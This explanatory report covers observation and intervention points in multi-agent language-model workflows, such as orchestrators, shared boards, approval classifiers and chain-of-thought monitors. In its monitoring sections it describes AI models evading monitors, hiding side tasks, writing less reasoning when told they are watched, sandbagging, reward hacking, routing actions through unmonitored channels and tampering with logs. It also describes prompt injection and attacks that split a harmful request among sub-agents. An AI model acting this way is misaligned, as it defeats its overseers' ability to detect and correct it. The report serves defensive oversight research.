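# Monitoring and intervention points in multi-agent language-model workflows

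## How language-model agents are joined into a workflow

A large language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word, or piece of a word. An agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing an action such as a web search or a message, reading the result and choosing again. Several agents can work on one task. For example, one may plan a research project while others search the web for it, or each may write a different part of a program. A multi-agent workflow consists of the agents, their tools, the data stores they share and the routes their messages take.

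The design of a workflow determines how well anyone can monitor it. A monitor may be a person, a program or another language model. An observation point is a place where a monitor can read messages, reasoning or actions, and an intervention point is a place where it can hold, change or stop them. If every message goes through one agent, a monitor placed there can read all the traffic between agents, but that traffic is spread over many routes when agents write to one another directly.

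### Agents, tool calls and messages

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent as a language model plus scaffolding, the ordinary software that connects the model to its surroundings. The model only produces output such as text. To act, it writes a tool call, a structured request such as a search query or a command to run. The scaffolding executes the request and adds the result to the model's input for the next turn of the loop. Reid and colleagues caution that an agent "plans" in the sense that its output looks like what a planning human would write, whatever mechanism produces it.

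At each step, the model works from its context window, the text it can take in at once. This text includes the model's instructions, the record of its earlier steps, tool results and messages from other agents. The window holds a limited number of tokens (words or pieces of words), and text beyond that limit drops out. Agents therefore save notes to an outside store, their memory, and read them back later. A store that several agents can read and write is called shared memory.

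Two agents that run on the same model still have separate context windows. Neither has access to what the other has read until text passes between them. Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, a survey of multi-agent systems, write a message from agent $a_i$ to agent $a_j$ at time $t$ as

$$m_{i \to j,t} \sim \mathrm{Comm}_{\mathcal{C}}(\cdot \mid a_i, a_j, \mathcal{H}_{i,t})$$

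where $\mathcal{C}$ is the protocol for exchanging messages and $\mathcal{H}_{i,t}$ is all the information available to the sender at that moment. The symbol $\sim$ marks a random draw, so the same sender in the same situation can write different messages on different runs. The receiver gets $m$ but does not automatically get $\mathcal{H}$. A sub-agent may condense a long search into two sentences, and the agent that reads those sentences cannot tell from them alone what the search turned up.

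### The main topologies

A workflow's topology is the pattern of which agents can send messages to which others. Papers classify topologies differently. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026), following Guo and colleagues, lists layered, centralised, decentralised and shared-message-pool structures, while *AgentSoV* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses chains, orchestrated systems and branching graphs.

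In a chain, the simplest case, each agent passes its output to the next. Qi and colleagues regard chains as comparatively easy to debug because every agent has a definite input and a traceable output, but a mistake near the start can carry through the whole chain. In a branching graph, an agent may draw on the outputs of several earlier agents. In AEGIS, one data set that Zhang and colleagues use, each task runs through ten model calls. A link from one call to another means that the first call's response is part of the second call's input, and the links never form a loop.

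An orchestrator is an agent or program that splits a task, assigns the parts and combines the results. A sub-agent receives its part from the orchestrator and reports back to it. In a centralised design, assignments and results pass through one orchestrator. *InconLens* (2026) counts this design among the most widely used.

In a decentralised design, agents exchange messages or hand over tasks without going through an orchestrator. In the version described in *Agents that Matter* (2026), all agents work in parallel and share their findings with every other agent between rounds. The number of links grows quickly as agents are added. Sixteen agents connected this way have 240 one-way links, compared with 30 for an orchestrator with fifteen sub-agents. Reid and colleagues describe a looser arrangement in which peers need not share a single task. For example, a personnel agent, a finance agent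 and an IT agent might each have a standing job and have to discover one another when their work overlaps.

Agents can also communicate through a shared board, a store where they leave messages or files for one another. The older name is "blackboard", and *Terrarium* (2025) traces the idea to Hearsay-II, a speech-recognition system in which separate "knowledge sources" worked through a central store. In systems built on language models, the board is typically a shared dictionary, database or structured document, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). An agent can post to the board without knowing who, if anyone, will read the entry.

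### Two systems in use

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes an orchestrator design used in one of the company's commercial products. When a user submits a question, a lead agent plans an approach and saves the plan to memory, because text beyond 200,000 tokens is cut from its context window. It then creates sub-agents, typically three to five at a time, and gives each one an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and limits to the task. The sub-agents search independently and return their findings. The lead agent combines these and either starts another round or passes everything to a separate agent that adds citations.

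This design depends heavily on the quality of the assignments, because the sub-agents cannot coordinate among themselves. When early sub-agents were told only to research the semiconductor shortage, one looked into the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. In the June 2025 version, the lead agent also waited for each batch of sub-agents to finish before continuing, so it could not steer them while they worked. Waiting kept coordination simple but created bottlenecks, and Anthropic expected that letting the agents work concurrently would eventually improve performance enough to justify the added complexity. On Anthropic's internal evaluation, the system outperformed a single agent running Claude Opus 4 by 90.2%, but it used about fifteen times as many tokens as an ordinary chat.

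Agents can coordinate through a shared board without an orchestrator. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes an Anthropic experiment in which 16 agents wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine code. They produced 100,000 lines over nearly 2,000 sessions. Each agent worked in an isolated environment on its own copy of a shared code repository. To claim a task, an agent wrote a small text file into a folder of current tasks. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control software forced the second to pick another. When an agent finished, it merged the others' changes with its own, uploaded the result and deleted its claim.

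Carlini built no other method of communication, and each agent chose its own next task, usually the most obvious remaining problem. This worked well while there were many separate failing tests. It broke down on the Linux kernel, which is effectively one giant task, because every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes. Carlini solved this without an orchestrator by changing the test program so that GCC, an established compiler, compiled most of the files, which gave different agents different bugs to work on.

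A board can also come about by accident. Edwards-Alexander (2026), in *An Accidental Blackboard*, reports on ten engineers at the consultancy Thoughtworks whose coding agents shared one repository. To catch build failures early, the engineers told the agents to save their changes continually and keep pulling in everyone else's. The shared changes included the agents' plan files. When one agent marked a line of a plan as in progress, another would read this, leave the line alone and later read the first agent's notes on how it had done the work. The engineers noticed the pattern only after it had started, and then began to make use of it. Edwards-Alexander traces it to a single prompt but doubts that he could reliably produce it again. This is one team's account of a few days' work, without measurements, but it is a good reason to distrust any list of message routes that leaves out the files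 agents can write to.

### One wrong answer, step by step

Zhang and colleagues illustrate their statistical model of workflows with a small example that is useful well beyond it. An orchestrator has two sub-agents, a web searcher and a coder. The question is which two countries of ASEAN, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, have the capitals that lie furthest apart. The work goes as follows:

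1. The orchestrator writes a fact sheet and a plan.
2. The orchestrator instructs the searcher to retrieve the relevant capitals.
3. The searcher returns a candidate pair, Jakarta and Bangkok. The pair is wrong.
4. The orchestrator passes the pair to the coder.
5. The coder constructs an answer from it and returns the answer to the orchestrator.
6. The orchestrator delivers the final response to the user.

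After the plan, the orchestrator sends or receives every message. The error enters at step 3, and before step 4 the wrong pair is in the orchestrator's context window with nothing built on it. Comparing the pair's distance with that of a few other pairs at this point could expose the mistake before the coder starts, though the orchestrator might not make the comparison. The coder could make it too, but Reid and colleagues expect agents generally to accept flawed input from other agents uncritically.

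Now let the searcher write directly to the coder:

1. The orchestrator writes a fact sheet and a plan.
2. The orchestrator instructs the searcher to find the capitals and send them to the coder.
3. The searcher sends Jakarta and Bangkok to the coder.
4. The coder constructs an answer and returns it to the orchestrator.
5. The orchestrator delivers the final response.

This version saves a message, but the orchestrator first sees the wrong pair of cities in a finished answer. Somebody who later finds that the answer is wrong may not be able to tell from it alone whether the searcher retrieved the wrong cities or the coder reasoned badly from the right ones. A monitor on the route between searcher and coder could show which happened, but only if somebody knew about the route and put a monitor there.

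With a shared board, the searcher would post the pair and the coder would find it there. The orchestrator would again receive nothing at that moment, but the pair would stay on the board, where a monitor with access could read it.

### Who decides, and where messages pass

The word "centralised" usually covers two separate facts about a workflow: who decides what happens next, and what path messages take. Qi and colleagues define the centralised design by both, with a single orchestrator that holds the authority and gathers the information. Their distributed design changes both, with agents making decisions locally and communicating directly with their peers.

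In Anthropic's research system, the lead agent assigns the work and also receives the sub-agents' reports, although the company also recommends letting sub-agents store some outputs directly in a file system and send the lead agent only a reference. In the second version of the capitals example, the orchestrator still decides who does what, but the crucial message doesn't pass through it. In Carlini's compiler team, no agent assigned tasks to the others, but every claim on a task and every finished change passed through one repository.

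The definitions in *Agents that Matter* also show that a diagram of the links between agents may not reveal which agent assigns the work. The paper's hybrid design links an orchestrator to its sub-agents and all the sub-agents to each other. Every agent can therefore write to every other, so for a given group of agents, the hybrid has the same set of links as the paper's decentralised design. The two designs differ in that one agent in the hybrid assigns the work.

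Some authors separate the question of who controls the agents from the question of how they communicate. *A Taxonomy of Hierarchical Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) treats control as a separate scale, from one leader who directs everyone to no fixed leaders at all. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) observes that agents without a central coordinator may interact either directly or through a shared environment. A system in which agents communicate through a shared message board can also have a central decision-maker. In the system that *Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture* (2025) presents, a control unit repeatedly selects which agents act next, based on the user's question, the messages on the board and the agents' abilities. The agents have no memories of their own, because the board stores all their messages.

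| Design | Who decides what happens next | Where messages pass |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed chain | The designer, in advance | From each agent to the next |
| Fixed branching graph | The designer, in advance | Along several branches, which may join again |
| Orchestrator with sub-agents | The orchestrator | Through the orchestrator |
| Orchestrator, with direct links between sub-agents | The orchestrator | Partly through the orchestrator, partly around it |
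| Direct exchange between peers | Each agent | Between any linked pair |
| Shared board | Each agent | Through the board |
| Shared board with a control unit | The control unit | Through the board |

An overseer can use the last column mainly to see where to read, and the middle column to see where an order would take effect. Someone watching Carlini's repository could have followed every claim and every uploaded change. But there was no lead agent to instruct, so halting the work would have required shutting down sixteen separate environments or blocking the repository.

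### What oversight is for

The searcher's message, "Jakarta and Bangkok", could read the same whether the searcher made an honest mistake or somebody tampered with it.

An honest error by one agent can compound as other agents rely on it. Reid and colleagues give the hypothetical case of a forecasting agent that misreads "10.5K units" on a bar chart as "105K units". A purchasing agent trusts the forecast and places rush orders for ten times the material needed, and a production agent then plans from the same inflated number.

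Outsiders can also plant instructions in the material agents read, an attack called prompt injection. A web page might contain a line, invisible to human visitors, that tells any agent reading it to report a certain pair of cities or to pass a harmful command to the coder. *Terrarium* cites research in which compromising a single agent lets an attack spread to all the others, so every message route could carry an attack.

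Finally, an agent may do things that nobody asked for or that its overseers have ruled out. Mild cases only waste resources, as when Anthropic's early lead agents sometimes created 50 sub-agents for a simple question. It would be far more serious if a searcher used its tools to enter systems outside its assignment, or concealed what it had done. Reid and colleagues mostly set aside deliberate deception because they judged, in July 2025, that most risks to organisations came from agents with too little ability rather than too much. They still advised readers to follow the research on scheming, in which an agent covertly pursues its own aims.

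## What can be observed and stopped at each step of a workflow

In the capitals example, a monitor could have read the text at every step up to and including the searcher's message, "Jakarta and Bangkok". First, the scaffolding placed the orchestrator's instruction in the searcher's prompt. The model then wrote its reasoning and a search query, and the scaffolding ran the query and put the results in the next prompt. After one or more such rounds, the searcher wrote its message.

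At most points where a monitor can observe a step in the workflow, it can also stop that step, because a tool call has no effect until the scaffolding executes it, and a message has no effect until another agent reads it.

### Seven observation points

| Point | What it shows | What it hides | Can a monitor still stop the step? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The instructions, messages and tool results the model is about to process | What the model will make of them | Yes, before the model runs |
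| Written reasoning | Often the plan and the reason for it | Whatever the model works out without writing, leaves out or rewords | Yes, if the scaffolding waits before it executes the action |
| Outgoing message | What the next agent will read | The evidence behind the message | Yes, until delivery |
| Tool call | The exact action the model requests | The purpose, and often the contents of files the action uses | Yes, until execution |
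| Shared store | What agents leave for one another, including files nobody meant as messages | Who has acted on an entry, and why | Yes, if writes need approval; otherwise only until another agent reads the entry |
| Network and system logs | The connections, files and programs the agent actually used | The purpose, and usually the content of encrypted traffic | No, but a firewall at the same place can refuse a connection |
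| Final output | The result the user will receive | How the agents arrived at it | Only its delivery; earlier actions have already taken effect |

A tool call specifies the action exactly, but that may not be enough to judge it. Cursor, which makes a programming tool with built-in agents, gives the example of a command that runs a script, whose safety depends on what the script contains. Cursor's monitor can therefore open files before it decides. *EPISTEME* (2026) presents scaffolding that requires the agent to attach a declaration of intent to every tool call and compares this declaration with the effects it observes.

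Some faults produce no unusual action for a monitor to detect. *Cadence* (2026) reports a test of LivePlan, a monitor that intervenes when a coding agent's actions match fixed patterns. LivePlan never intervened in 35 of 152 failed tasks. Two experts read those runs and found, among other things, that some agents had chosen the wrong code to repair or had fixed only part of a bug.

A record of calls and results can also miss a change that a model makes to a result. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) describes agents that solve arithmetic problems with a faulty calculator. The calculator returns 29 where the correct value is 30, and the model continues with 30 without making another tool call. The model's correction was right here, but a searcher could replace a correct result with a wrong one in the same way, and the record would contain no step where the change happened.

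When agents share a store, the timing of an intervention matters more than access to the store. The engineers at Thoughtworks could have read their agents' plan files at any time, but deleting a bad entry would not have removed it from the context window of an agent that had already read it.

Network and system logs are useful because they don't depend on the agent's own account of its work, provided the agent cannot edit them. The Indian Express reports that roughly one in five of the agents in the July 2026 attack on the company Hugging Face tried to tamper with their own activity records. For this reason, in October 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous behaviour, called on developers to treat observability tools as security-critical infrastructure.

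The final output is the easiest thing to check and gives the least information about the process. *What Resolve Rate Hides* (2026) found that coding runs that solved their task still differed in how much work failed along the way and when they made progress.

### Approval before a step and review after it

A blocking monitor must approve a step before the scaffolding executes it, so it can prevent harm, but the agent has to wait. A reviewing monitor reads the record afterwards without delaying the agent, but it can only limit or repair harm that has already happened.

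The delay depends on who or what gives the approval. A person may take seconds or hours. A language model is faster, and developers reduce the wait further by checking in two stages. According to InfoQ (2026), a fast first filter in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets safe tool calls through and passes only doubtful ones to a slower analysis. If the fast check takes $t_1$ seconds and sends a share $p$ of calls to a slow check of $t_2$ seconds, the average wait per call is

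$$t_1 + p\,t_2$$

Suppose the fast check takes half a second, the slow one takes five seconds, and 8.5% of calls need both. The average wait is then about 0.9 seconds, which adds around three minutes over a chain of 200 calls. Sending every call through the slow check alone would add almost seventeen minutes. Agents working in parallel wait at the same time, so the workflow's total delay depends on its longest chain of dependent steps.

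These timings are invented, but Srikumar and Nguyen report a similar reduction in computation in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (2026). Anthropic cut the computing overhead of one set of real-time classifiers, which look for policy violations in model outputs, from 23% to about 1% by running a light check on everything and a more intensive one on the small share it flagged. Cursor found that minimal reasoning did not always give the fastest check, because a model that struggled to understand a tool call could spend longer on it and still judge it badly.

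"Approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve, also weakens human approval. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this among users of Claude Code, which long asked before it ran commands or changed files. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. The low rate could just mean that most requests are harmless, but a controlled test that Anthropic ran on its own product also points to inattention. Hyrax's *Claude Code Goes Auto-Default Aug 14* (2026) reports that Anthropic planted dangerous commands in the work of 1,053 paid testers, who caught 13.6% of them, while its automatic classifier caught 89%.

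A human approver's job is harder when a workflow uses several agents. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) describes an approval screen that shows what one agent intends to do, but not that a second agent will then call a payment service and a third will change a financial database. The approver authorizes the whole sequence with one click. The paper lists this as a threat but doesn't measure how often it occurs.

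Automatic approval has to balance missed dangers against false alarms. gu-log (2026), a secondary source, gives Anthropic's figures for an earlier test of the classifier. On 10,000 real tool calls, the first stage wrongly flagged 8.5%, and the second stage reduced this to 0.4%, which spared users many interruptions. But the second stage also cleared some calls that the first had rightly flagged. On 52 real examples of agents overstepping their instructions, the share that got through rose from 6.6% after the first stage to 17% after both. The 17% is a rough estimate because it is based on only 52 examples.

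An approval step can fail even when the classifier is good. The Indian Express describes a monitor from METR that reviews each proposed action and sends doubtful ones to a person. METR identified four ways this can fail: the action may fall outside the monitor's criteria, never reach the monitor, escape detection, or be mistakenly approved by the human reviewer. The second failure is a particular concern in workflows with many message routes, because a check on tool calls doesn't catch a file that one agent leaves for another.

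The usefulness of after-the-fact review depends on how soon it happens and what the agents can do in the meantime. IT Brief Australia reports that one version of OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents reviewed sessions within 30 minutes after they ended. That is soon enough to catch a bad code change before its release, but too late to stop an email from being sent.

A finished agent's work can still be reviewed before the next agent acts. According to BestHub's *Claude Code Auto Mode Eliminates Manual Approvals*, auto mode checks a sub-agent's assignment before launch, checks each of its tool calls, and reviews its full history when it finishes. If malicious content appears to have diverted the sub-agent, the classifier attaches a warning to the result. By then it is too late to stop the sub-agent's actions, but the orchestrator has not yet built on them. In the capitals example,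 the same check would come after the searcher replies and before the coder receives its assignment.

### How much written reasoning reveals

Developers train many current models to write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A chain of thought is useful for monitoring because it can contain the motive for an action. For example, the searcher's reasoning might show whether it returned the wrong cities by mistake or on purpose.

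OpenAI researchers published two studies on this in 2025. One, by Baker and colleagues, examined reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in a task's scoring instead of doing the task. According to *EPISTEME*'s summary, a weaker model that read the agent's chain of thought detected reward hacking in coding tasks far better than one that read only its actions.

Guan and colleagues built a broader set of tests, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes. One model performs a task, and a second, the monitor, answers a question about what the first did. The researchers vary whether the monitor sees the chain of thought, the actions, or both, and compare its answers with known facts about the run. The tests pose three kinds of question:

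- Did a change to the task, such as an added hint, influence the answer?
- Which steps did the model take, on a problem with few valid solutions?
- Does the output have some measurable property, such as a reward hack?

The score, g-mean², is the true positive rate multiplied by the true negative rate. The true positive rate, or recall, is the share of cases with the behaviour that are flagged, and the true negative rate is the share of cases without it that are not flagged. A monitor that flags everything therefore scores zero. Monitors that could read the chain of thought did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions, and they generally did better still when the chain of thought was longer.

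METR (2026), working with OpenAI, measured how seeing an agent's reasoning affects a monitor's ability to catch hidden side tasks. Agents received a main task, such as looking up an election result, and a second one to carry out without alerting a monitor. The monitors saw only the main task and the record of the run, and METR set their thresholds so that they flagged 5% of benign runs. When GPT-5 completed its side task, the monitors caught it 52% of the time on average when the record left out its reasoning and 80% when the record included it. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 the figures were 72% and 78%, but METR had only summaries of that model's reasoning. These figures reflect a July 2026 correction; METR first reported a much larger gap for GPT-5.

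A monitor's precision, the share of its alarms that are correct, depends on how common the misconduct is, so it can be far lower than an 80% catch rate. Suppose 100 of 10,000 runs contain a hidden task. A monitor with METR's rates would catch 80 of them and also flag 495 runs without one, for a precision of about 14%. Without the reasoning, precision would be just under 10%. In both cases, someone would have to sort through several hundred false alarms.

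METR's test was small, with six main tasks and nine side tasks. Its agents had no special training in concealment, and most behaved quite suspiciously. OpenAI's o3-pro produced one of the better disguises. Its main task was to extract a password from a smaller model, and its side task was to copy a certain phrase into a file. It tried the phrase as a guess at the password, then saved it under "candidate passphrases". Every monitor gave the run a low suspicion score.

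The benefit of reading the reasoning also depends on the type of misconduct. *A False Average* (2026) found that about 77% of the reward hacks in one collection were recognisable from the actions alone. Reading the reasoning helps mainly with the other 23%, so an average over all cases can understate its importance.

### GPT-6 Astra and the present reliability of reasoning

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its *Safety overview* (2026) stated that the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. The system card attributes most of the decline in ordinary conditions to shorter reasoning, which was sometimes empty or nearly empty. Much of the gap closed when Astra reasoned at greater length, though not in every test.

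Astra can also change how it writes its chain of thought when instructed. OpenAI tested this by giving models rules for their reasoning, such as alternating capital and lowercase letters or thinking about something unrelated to the question. For passages of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the earlier GPT-5.5. Astra also relies less on written reasoning than Sol does. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated that, without a chain of thought, Astra could solve mathematics problems that take a person about 31 minutes, compared with under four minutes for Sol. The institute cautioned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training.

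The results were more worrying when OpenAI told Astra to misbehave. In one test, OpenAI told Astra to attack a decoy system, and a monitor that read only the chain of thought caught every successful attack. When OpenAI added a note that such a monitor was present, without asking Astra to evade it, Astra wrote much less and the monitor caught substantially fewer attacks. Some successful attacks came with no written reasoning. A monitor that could also read the actions still caught all of them.

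Monitoring actions helps much less when a model deliberately underperforms. OpenAI instructed Astra to give wrong answers on a multiple-choice test and to avoid detection. A monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the cases, compared with nearly all of Sol's. On a programming test, the first layer of OpenAI's production monitor, which reads actions as well as reasoning, caught 2.1%. OpenAI concludes that it probably could not reliably catch covert underperformance. A searcher that deliberately searched badly would be an example.

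There are limits to what Astra can hide. OpenAI asked it to secretly solve hard mathematics problems while it worked on software, choosing problems that Astra can solve only with written reasoning. A monitor with full access always noticed. OpenAI therefore thinks that evasion may be largely confined to misconduct that takes little reasoning. It also stresses that Astra violates safety and security restrictions less often than Sol overall, and that most of the observed evasion was under instruction. The tests therefore mainly measure what Astra can do when told to, and provide little evidence of how often it would do so unprompted.

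A better monitor may not be enough to catch misconduct from a model's reasoning. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) examines models trained with a badly specified reward, whose reasoning often gave no sign of the resulting misconduct. Replacing a weak monitor with a much stronger one raised g-mean², which runs from 0 to 1, by only about 0.1. Training a model against the monitor is also risky. *A False Average* notes that Baker and colleagues found this teaches models to obscure their reasoning.

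Developers also disagree about whether a monitor should receive the agent's reasoning. OpenAI's production monitor receives it together with the actions. According to Samsen Knowledge, the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode receives only user messages and tool calls, so that the agent's justifications cannot influence its decisions. One of OpenAI's tests supports this concern. Astra sent a request through an unmonitored route and described this as a permitted test, and a monitor with full access did not flag it. But a monitor without the reasoning lacks the best available evidence of intent. For now, it seems reasonable to treat incriminating reasoning as grounds for an alarm and to give little weight to reasoning that is empty or looks harmless.

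People outside the developer may lack even this evidence. During the AI Security Institute's tests, the API did not consistently return summaries of Astra's reasoning, and in long simulated cyberattacks up to 80% of them were missing.

Future model architectures could make reasoning harder to monitor. Looped transformers run data through the same layers of the network repeatedly, which allows more computation before the model writes a word. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts objected to OpenAI's use of this design in Astra. Their main fear was that other companies would take the technique further, until reasoning became completely opaque. OpenAI is fairly sure that the architecture did not cause Astra's greater control over its chain of thought.

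### Agents that exchange vectors instead of text

In some research systems, one agent passes another its key-value cache (KV cache) instead of a written message. The cache stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, that each layer of the language model computes for every token. The model uses them when it processes later tokens, and storing them avoids computing them again. The second agent can then continue as if it had processed the first agent's text itself. *Agent Primitives* (2026) describes a version in which software joins the first agent's cache to the cache of the second agent's instructions, and the second agent starts writing from there.

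*Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) describes a chain of four agents in which only the last writes any text. The first three reason in vectors as well as communicating in them. Each agent adds its own vectors to the end of the memory it inherits, so after agent $i$ has worked the memory has three parts:

$$M_i = [\,M_{i-1},\; P_i,\; R_i\,]$$

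Here $P_i$ holds the vectors from reading the agent's own input, $R_i$ holds those from its unwritten reasoning, and $M_{i-1}$ holds everything the earlier agents passed on.

Researchers are pursuing ways for models to communicate without text because writing a message and reading it again takes time and can lose detail. Khare, in *Think Before You Speak* (2026), reports that the receiving model began its answer up to 12.2 times sooner than with text. In one setting tested in *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026), exchanging caches beat text in 33 of 36 combinations of models and tasks.

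If the searcher and coder worked this way, the words "Jakarta and Bangkok" might first appear in the coder's answer. A monitor between them could copy the vectors or block their transfer, but it would have no text to base that decision on. In the four-agent chain, the first three agents' written reasoning disappears along with their messages, so two rows of the table are lost. The prompts and final output remain readable, and any tool calls would too, because a search engine still needs a text query.

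There are partial remedies. *Draft-KV* (2026) trains the vectors so that text can be reconstructed from them, although the text may omit some of what the receiving agent uses. *When Latent Agents Lie* (2026) mentions designs that combine vectors with text to keep more control. A monitor could also check the vectors for signs of misconduct, as *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) attempts for reward hacking within a single model. Such a monitor can flag the behaviour it was built to recognise, but an overseer could not use it to find out which two cities the searcher sent.

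## The orchestrator as a single observation point

In a centralised design, the orchestrator's record holds the instructions it sent, the answers it received and the decisions it made in between, but not the work other agents did to produce those answers.

### What the record contains

In Microsoft's Magentic-One, a well-known centralised system, a lead orchestrator directs four specialised agents, including a web searcher and a coder (*Magentic-One*, 2024). According to *AgentX* (2025), the orchestrator first fills in a fact sheet under four headings (facts given in the task, facts to look up, facts to derive, and educated guesses) and then writes a plan.

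From then on, the orchestrator works in rounds. *Magentic-UI* (2025), which presents a related system that asks the user to approve the plan, describes the loop. In each round, the orchestrator writes a progress ledger, a structured note on how the current step is going. If the ledger indicates that a new plan is needed, the orchestrator goes back to planning. Otherwise, it sends the instruction in the ledger to the agent listed there.

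For the capitals question, the record would build up like this:

| Step | What enters the orchestrator's record | What stays outside it |
|---|---|---|
| The orchestrator plans | The question, the fact sheet and the plan | Any reasoning the model did not write down |
| It instructs the searcher | The exact assignment | How the searcher interprets it |
| The searcher works | Nothing | Its reasoning, its queries, the pages it opened and the candidates it rejected |
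| The searcher replies | "Jakarta and Bangkok" | Why it chose this pair |
| The orchestrator takes stock | A decision to continue, replan or stop | Evidence that could show the decision is wrong |
| It instructs the coder | The pair, and the request for an answer | How the coder interprets the request |
| The coder works and replies | The finished answer | The code it ran and the files it changed |
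| The orchestrator answers the user | The final response | Nothing new |

The orchestrator in *HTN-Orchestrate* (2026) can send out follow-up work, such as a check on a disputed claim, before a whole batch of sub-agents has finished. It keeps one list of the reports that have come back and another of the assignments still running. A monitor could use the two lists to tell which answers were still missing when the orchestrator stopped.

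The best reason to monitor the orchestrator is that no other agent's record covers the whole task. Reid and colleagues point out that sub-agents generally cannot see all of it. Someone who reads only the searcher's record can check whether the searcher followed its instruction, but not whether the instruction was right. The orchestrator's record contains both the user's question and the instructions given to sub-agents. If the question is about capitals and the instruction is about largest cities, a reader can notice the mismatch before the search starts.

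*InconLens*, a tool for comparing repeated runs of the same task, uses the orchestrator's messages as a compact summary of each run. It sets aside the sub-agents' logs because they are full of low-level detail. It then converts each orchestrator message into a vector that represents its meaning and compares that vector with the previous message's. When the similarity drops below a threshold, the software marks a boundary, because the orchestrator has probably moved on to a new goal. A language model then describes each segment, and a developer corrects the resulting list of milestones.

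The sub-agents' replies are worth keeping along with the orchestrator's own messages. Zhang and colleagues hid the outputs of one type of agent at a time and tested how well their statistical model could find the step that caused a run to fail. On Magentic-One, hiding the web searcher's outputs reduced accuracy most, although observing a well-chosen tenth of all the stages was enough to match the accuracy of full observation.

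### A harmful request split among sub-agents

Someone who wants an agent to do something harmful may split the request into innocent-looking parts. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) call this a decomposition attack. In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to find a company's staff portal, draft an email from the IT department, open an email account, send the email and save the replies. An honest IT worker might make several of these requests, but together they are a way to steal passwords.

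If $h$ is the harmful goal and $q_1, \dots, q_k$ are the requests, the definition is

$$\bigcup_i q_i \models h \quad\text{and}\quad q_i \not\models h \ \text{ for every } i$$

where $\models$ means "is enough to accomplish". All the requests together accomplish the goal, and none does so alone.

In a workflow, each agent has its own trace, and in a sub-agent's trace the orchestrator takes the place of the user. If the orchestrator sends each request to a different sub-agent, one trace contains the search for the portal and another contains the draft email. The traces together contain enough to accomplish $h$, but no single sub-agent's trace does. A monitor that reads each sub-agent's trace separately has the same limitation as one that reads a conversation one message at a time and retains nothing between messages. The orchestrator's trace contains every request because the orchestrator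 sent them all, so Pramod and colleagues conclude that it is the natural place to monitor.

They don't test this conclusion. All of their roughly 6,200 transcripts involve a single agent, but the results give some idea of how much a wider view helps. Gemma 4 26B-A4B, which the researchers used to judge the agent's actions, flagged 78% of the split attacks when given only the agent's current message and 94% when given everything up to that point. Both times, it was allowed to flag at most 10% of harmless transcripts. The gain might be larger with several agents. The single agent had all the earlier requests in its context, so its messages could hint at the overall goal, whereas a sub-agent given only its own part of the task has less to reveal.

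The monitors were worse at timing. Pramod and colleagues checked whether the first flag came between the agent's first commitment to something harmful and the act that completed the goal. With the full history, the monitor's first flag fell in that window in 43% of attacks, and the best method they tried with this model reached about 50%. Most of the misses were flags raised too early, often on preparatory steps that did no direct harm. More history may not be enough either. The paper cites an experiment by Hills and others in which an agent spread a hidden task across several proposed code changes. Monitors that were only given more history missed it, and only one that kept track of mounting suspicion caught it.

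Reading only the orchestrator's trace also takes much less compute than reading all the traces together. A monitor that rereads the whole history at each new message processes a total of $n(n+1)/2$ messages over a trace of length $n$. If an orchestrator and ten sub-agents produce 40 messages each, the monitor processes 820 messages for the orchestrator's trace alone and 97,020 for all eleven traces combined.

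The argument for watching the orchestrator doesn't extend to prompt injection. The planted instruction arrives in a tool result that the searcher reads, and the searcher may act on it at once. Both events appear in the searcher's trace, but the orchestrator receives only what the searcher reports afterwards. In half of the injection transcripts, the harmful stretch lasted two messages or fewer, so an attack on a searcher could easily end before any reply reached the orchestrator.

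### What the record leaves out

According to Anthropic's developer documentation, a sub-agent's tool calls and their results stay inside the sub-agent, and only its final message returns to the agent that called it. Anthropic designed it this way so that a sub-agent can read dozens of files without filling the calling agent's context window. For tasks that involve a direct comparison, the guidelines for Anthropic's research system suggest two to four sub-agents with 10 to 15 tool calls each. Four sub-agents could therefore make 60 calls, and the lead agent would receive only four reports.

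Suppose the searcher in the capitals example opens two pages. One has a table of distances that covers only some of the ASEAN countries, with Jakarta and Bangkok at the top. The other covers all of them and lists a pair that is further apart, but the searcher dismisses it as an unreliable blog and reports Jakarta and Bangkok as the answer. A monitor reading the orchestrator's record would find a clear assignment, an answer that fits it and a decision to continue. The monitor could calculate the distances itself, but it couldn't know that the searcher had found a better answer and rejected it.

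Anthropic had a similar problem with its research system. Users complained that the agents missed obvious information, and the engineers couldn't see whether the agents were using bad queries, choosing poor sources or running into tool failures. They could diagnose the causes only after adding full tracing. Human testers also noticed that early agents consistently chose content farms (sites that mass-produce pages to rank high in search results) over better sources such as academic papers. This preference would not have been visible in a short summary that gave no sources.

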